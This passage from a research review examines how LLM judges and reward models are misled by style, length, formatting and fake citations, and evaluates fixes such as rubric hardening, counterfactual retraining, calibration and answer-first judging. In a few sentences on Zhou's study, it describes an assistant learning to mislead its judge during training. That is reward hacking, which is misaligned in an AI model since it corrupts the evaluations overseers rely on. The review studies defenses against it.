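5. The revision stands only if the flawed response now loses points and a reviewer model approves the changes.
6. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted revision.

In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

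The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses from nine sets, with one response in each pair known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best rival method reached 74.0%. On one group of tests, the repaired rubrics averaged only 4.66 items, up from 4.36, so the gain didn't come from longer lists.

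Writing out the flawed responses was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws. The main results don't include a judge that compares the two responses without a rubric, so they show which rubrics are better but not whether rubrics work better than direct comparison.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small models. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival method had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval than RubricArmor (40.0% against 39.6%). When win rates were adjusted for length, RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9%, which suggests that less of its improvement came from longer answers.

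RubricArmor might generate an attack like response A against the layperson's rubric, then add an item for the drug interaction. But the attacker would have to think of that flaw and the quality judge would have to recognize it. Models now know many drug interactions, so the method could work well here. It protects less where the models have the same gaps in knowledge, and the researchers warn that a quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

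### Adding penalties

Since rubrics give so little weight to faults, an obvious fix is to add negative criteria. He, Li and colleagues reported success with a negative criterion that penalized verbose self-evaluation, but they designed it to target a habit they had already seen. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted negative criteria more generally but did not test the idea.

Results on HealthBench offer a hint that giving more weight to criteria about avoiding faults might help. These criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics used for training. On 33.0% of HealthBench prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric but the original model when it did not. On the prompts that came with the training rubrics, the figure was 70.4%. The comparison is not a fair test of penalties, however,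 because the questions differed and the model had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

Penalties can also make a better response score lower than a weaker one. In *JudgmentBench*, the judge deducted points for each occurrence of a fault, so a longer response had more chances to lose points. GPT-5.4 gave excellent responses more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). It put the two levels in the intended order on 83% of tasks without deductions, but on only 37% with them.

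Those deductions may have been correct. If the excellent responses did contain more invented or irrelevant material, the mistake was calling them excellent. Removing the deductions made little difference for the lawyers, so GPT-5.4 may instead have found too many faults. The study has no independent count of errors to show which explanation is right.

Negative criteria work best for faults that a judge can see in the text, such as padding, contradictions and false claims. They help less with omissions. "Fails to warn about bleeding" only restates the doctor's item as a negative, so someone still has to know that the response should include the warning.

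## Retraining judges and giving them ways to check

The corrections in this section change the judge itself or what it can find out, rather than statistically adjusting scores after voting or using rubrics to change the question the judge answers. In the noticing model, some lower the weight of visible features, while others raise the chance of noticing a difference that is hard to spot.

In the medicine example, response A wins 57% of the quick votes. If raters gave its list no weight, A would win 39%. The 70% of raters who miss the bleeding warning would then have no basis for choosing, so they would split evenly. If raters instead kept valuing the list but noticed the warning as often as they notice the list (90% of the time), A would win about 30%.

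Retraining judges or giving them instructions has weakened some style preferences, left others in place and occasionally overcorrected. Helping judges check responses has produced some larger gains, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. In one case, false approvals fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

### Training on pairs where style loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with a method called counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples of attractive features in losing responses:

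1. The researchers label the responses in existing preference data for a feature, such as jargon.
2. They select pairs in which neither response has the feature.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add it.
4. The new pair keeps the original verdict, so the response with jargon loses.

The verdict should still be right if the rewrite changes only style. But if a longer version also adds useful facts, it might deserve to win, and the new label would be wrong.

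After retraining, average miscalibration over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
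| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the original reward models did not favor structure or sycophancy more than people did. The added pairs penalize a feature whether or not the model overvalued it.

The number of added pairs therefore matters. In the original training data, the response with a list won 65.5 of every 100 pairs in which only one response had a list. For each 100 of these pairs, adding 31 in which the list loses would lower its share of wins to 50%, and adding 100 would lower it to 33%. At 33%, a model trained only on these labels would give a list a penalty of about 0.72 points instead of a bonus of 0.64. To choose the right number, a developer has to know how much people actually value a list.

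Length corrections can overshoot too. Fein and colleagues found a length bias in every reward model they tested, though in several newer ones the bias was against long answers. They warn that efforts to remove a preference for length can leave a model favoring short wrong answers over right ones.

### Correcting a judge's confidence

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its stated confidence afterward. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that the longer response is better across a group of similar comparisons, but people chose the longer one in only 45% of them. Lowering the judge's confidence to 45% would reverse its verdicts in that group.

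CaLLM aims to make the judge's average error close to zero in every such group:

E[Y − f(X) | X is in group g, f(X) is in range I] ≈ 0,

where Y is 1 if a person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, f(X) is the judge's confidence in the first response, and I is a range of confidence, such as 50% to 60%. This requirement is known as multicalibration. Developers don't have to name the groups. A program searches for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content and style of each response.

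The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of human-labeled comparisons, including Arena votes, with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The calibration error associated with length fell by a median of about 60%, compared with at most 22% for other methods. When the program was also given which response was longer, the remaining error fell by about a third. Agreement with people's choices rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The gains were largest on the sets with tens of thousands of comparisons and smallest on the one with 709.

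But the target is what people chose, not which response was better. In the medicine example, 57% of the quick votes go to response A, so a judge perfectly calibrated to those votes would be 57% confident in A. A judge that preferred B because of the drug interaction could therefore switch to the wrong answer after the correction. The researchers acknowledge that the method inherits the limitations of its human labels.

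### Telling a judge to ignore style

The easiest correction is to add a warning to the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs in which one answer was right but the style favored the wrong one. It also tested a self-critique, in which the judge examines its first verdict for a named bias and then reconsiders. The table shows average accuracy for three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

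| What favored the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Assertive wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Fake citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The warning didn't help with length or formatting, but it helped a lot with fake citations. Perhaps a judge can act on "be suspicious of citations" more easily than on "ignore length", because a fake citation is a specific thing to discount. Accuracy on formatting also started high, which left little room for improvement.

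Self-critique worked better on length bias when the prompt named length as the possible bias. Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% with that prompt, but only to 94.8% when the prompt asked about "any systematic bias". With fake citations, Claude often recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The judges in Jeong's study similarly described a flaw and then preferred the flawed response.

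Having judges reason before giving a verdict can also weaken their preference for formatting. When Soumik required step-by-step analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference score for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. None of the strategies Soumik compared reduced the preference for padding in every judge. Soumik recommends either standardizing the formatting or telling judges to ignore it, but didn't test telling them to ignore it.

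A strict instruction can make a judge less able to detect real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had judges compare answers with and without citation-like details such as source labels. On pairs that human annotators mostly considered equal, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time. Stronger instructions to ignore citations reduced that rate to zero.

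In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. With stricter instructions, the judges started calling such pairs ties, though they could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time. A developer who checked only for bias and basic accuracy would not notice that the judges had become worse at recognizing the more complete answer.

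Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this loss by splitting the job into two calls. The first turns the answers into plain records of their conclusions, reasoning, unsupported claims and omissions, without the citations. The second compares the records. The judges then chose the complete answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

### Answering before judging

A developer can make the judge solve the problem first instead of asking it whether an answer looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this after training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about answers to grade-school math problems. The training raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were correct.

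When told to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. With this requirement, the judge approved 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the shown answer from the start.

A simple bound explains why this can work. If a judge solves a problem independently and approves only an exact match, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake:

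P(approves | wrong answer) ≤ 1 − P(judge solves the problem).

The judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false approval rate should have been at most about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so its supposed recomputation depended on the answer it was shown.

Using more judges was no substitute for retraining them or giving them ways to check. Zhou tried a panel of models from three families that approved an answer only if all three agreed, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The judges tended to find the same wrong answers plausible.

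The correction has three main conditions:

- **The judge must be able to solve the task.** On programming problems, Zhou selected each judge's favorite of 16 programs and measured how far its approval rate exceeded the true success rate. Answering first cut the excess from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points.
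- **The judge's mistakes must differ from the assistant's.** If both make the same error, the judge will approve it.
- **The answers must be easy to match.** Two numbers either agree or don't, but two good answers about ibuprofen can differ in many ways. Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work.

Having the judge answer the question first also prevented the problem from developing when this method supplied the training reward. In these runs, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The method stopped the assistant from learning to mislead the judge, but did not make it more accurate at mathematics.

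Zhou's judges assessed one answer at a time. In a pairwise judgment, a judge could choose whichever response matched its own answer, but it would have no basis for choosing if both matched or neither did. PRePair is less demanding because the judge evaluates each response before comparing them and never has to solve the problem itself.

A judge who drafts their own answer to the medicine question might mention the bleeding risk and so notice that A leaves it out. But if the draft covered only dose, timing and food, A would look even better.

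### Reference material

A judge that can't solve a problem may still recognize a right answer when given a reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the material three judges could see on seven benchmarks. The choice of material mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to follow, the revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering.

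An incomplete reference can make a judge miss faults it would otherwise catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could find outdated information with the help of a reference record. On 24 pairs where the record had a gap, Claude missed eight such faults. It caught seven of the eight when the researchers cast doubt on the record, but with so few pairs, the recovery could be due to chance.

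But false alarms also returned to about the level seen without a record. The judge seems to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the text, instead of deciding which to trust on each point. A reference answer about ibuprofen that omitted sertraline could mislead a judge in the same way as the layperson's rubric.

### Search, code and other checks

Search and code tools let a judge look for evidence that neither response supplies. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that first selects tools suited to the responses. For factual text, it splits each response into claims and searches the web for evidence about them. For code and mathematics, it runs programs. A language model then compares the responses using these results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge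 instead.

The test used pairs of long factual responses, with errors planted in one response of each pair. The system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the longer Arena-Hard prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own response first, so the higher starting accuracy suggests that answering before judging may help with longer text too, although the prompts also differ in other ways. Human raters without special expertise were right about 77% of the time when they chose a winner.

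On difficult programming problems, giving judges tools to run the code raised their accuracy from 38% to 72% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Without the tools, the judges usually chose the wrong program. GPT-4 had written the wrong programs, while the right ones came from an existing collection, so the judges may have been favoring a familiar style.

Tools were less useful elsewhere. On mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed, the system was right only about 56% of the time, and the Arena-Hard prompt did better without tools. On easy programming problems, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. In 9 of the 30 failures the researchers examined, the system had chosen the wrong tool, such as checking facts when the issue was whether to refuse an unsafe request.

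Another system is designed to keep an assistant's account of its own success from influencing the verdict. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the requirements of a computer task without seeing the assistant's work or its claims about it. Other models then run checks for each requirement. The final verdict distinguishes requirements that passed from those the models could not check.

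Sun and colleagues applied it to 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts. It ranked a successful attempt first on 30, compared with 24 when the same model only compared transcripts. A tie for first counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, which may favor a system with only a few possible verdicts. In two of the six failures, it accepted a bad attempt after relying on the state that the attempt had left behind.

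### Critiques for human raters

A written critique could help a rater notice a fault without searching for it. For example, a critique of response A might read, "This leaves out the bleeding risk of combining ibuprofen with sertraline." The rater would then have one specific claim to verify.

The self-critiques in Yin's study show that critiques can help LLM judges, but that poor ones do harm. A separate critic model, trained to detect other biases, lowered all three judges' accuracy on the formatting pairs. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.6%.

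People may react differently. The undergraduates in Zhu's study judged mathematics answers no better with a model's explanation than without one. Critiques might still work better, because they look for faults in an answer instead of defending it. Researchers could test this by showing raters accurate critiques of bad responses and plausible but mistaken critiques of good ones. The mistaken critiques are needed because a critic that objected to everything would look useful if researchers counted only the errors that raters caught.

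### Costs and open-ended answers

Retraining a judge takes a large one-time effort but adds no work to later judgments, while running checks adds work to every judgment.

| Correction | Main extra cost | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on added pairs | Rewriting responses and training once | Open-ended questions, against people's choices |
| CaLLM | Many human labels, plus embeddings for each pair | Mostly open-ended chat, against people's choices |
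| Instruction to ignore a cue | A few more words in the prompt | Questions with known answers |
| Self-critique | At least one more call | Questions with known answers |
| Plain records before comparing | One more call | Questions with known answers, including differences in reasoning |
| Answering first | Solving each problem | Mathematics and code |
| Search and code tools | Several calls and searches for each response | Long factual text with planted errors, code and mathematics |
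| Running checks on an agent's work | About ten times as long when used during the task | Computer tasks with automatic tests |

Even the more expensive prompts can cost much less than human judges. In Soumik's study, two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning cost about $0.001 per judgment, and the same procedure with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015. A million judgments would cost roughly $1,000 with Gemini or $15,000 with Claude. At the lawyers' median pace in *JudgmentBench*, a million comparisons would take 32,000 hours.

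Studies of open-ended answers mostly measure whether a judge agrees with people. Agreement can show that the judge no longer favors jargon more than people do, but not that it catches omissions that people miss. Long factual responses are a partial exception, because researchers can plant errors in them and check whether the judge finds them.

Training CaLLM on careful verdicts instead of quick votes could combine the two kinds of correction. Experts with references and enough time could check a sample of pairs, and CaLLM could then adjust the judge's confidence on the rest. This might make the judge less confident in tidy medical answers, but CaLLM's small gains on the 709-pair dataset suggest that the experts might have to check thousands of pairs.
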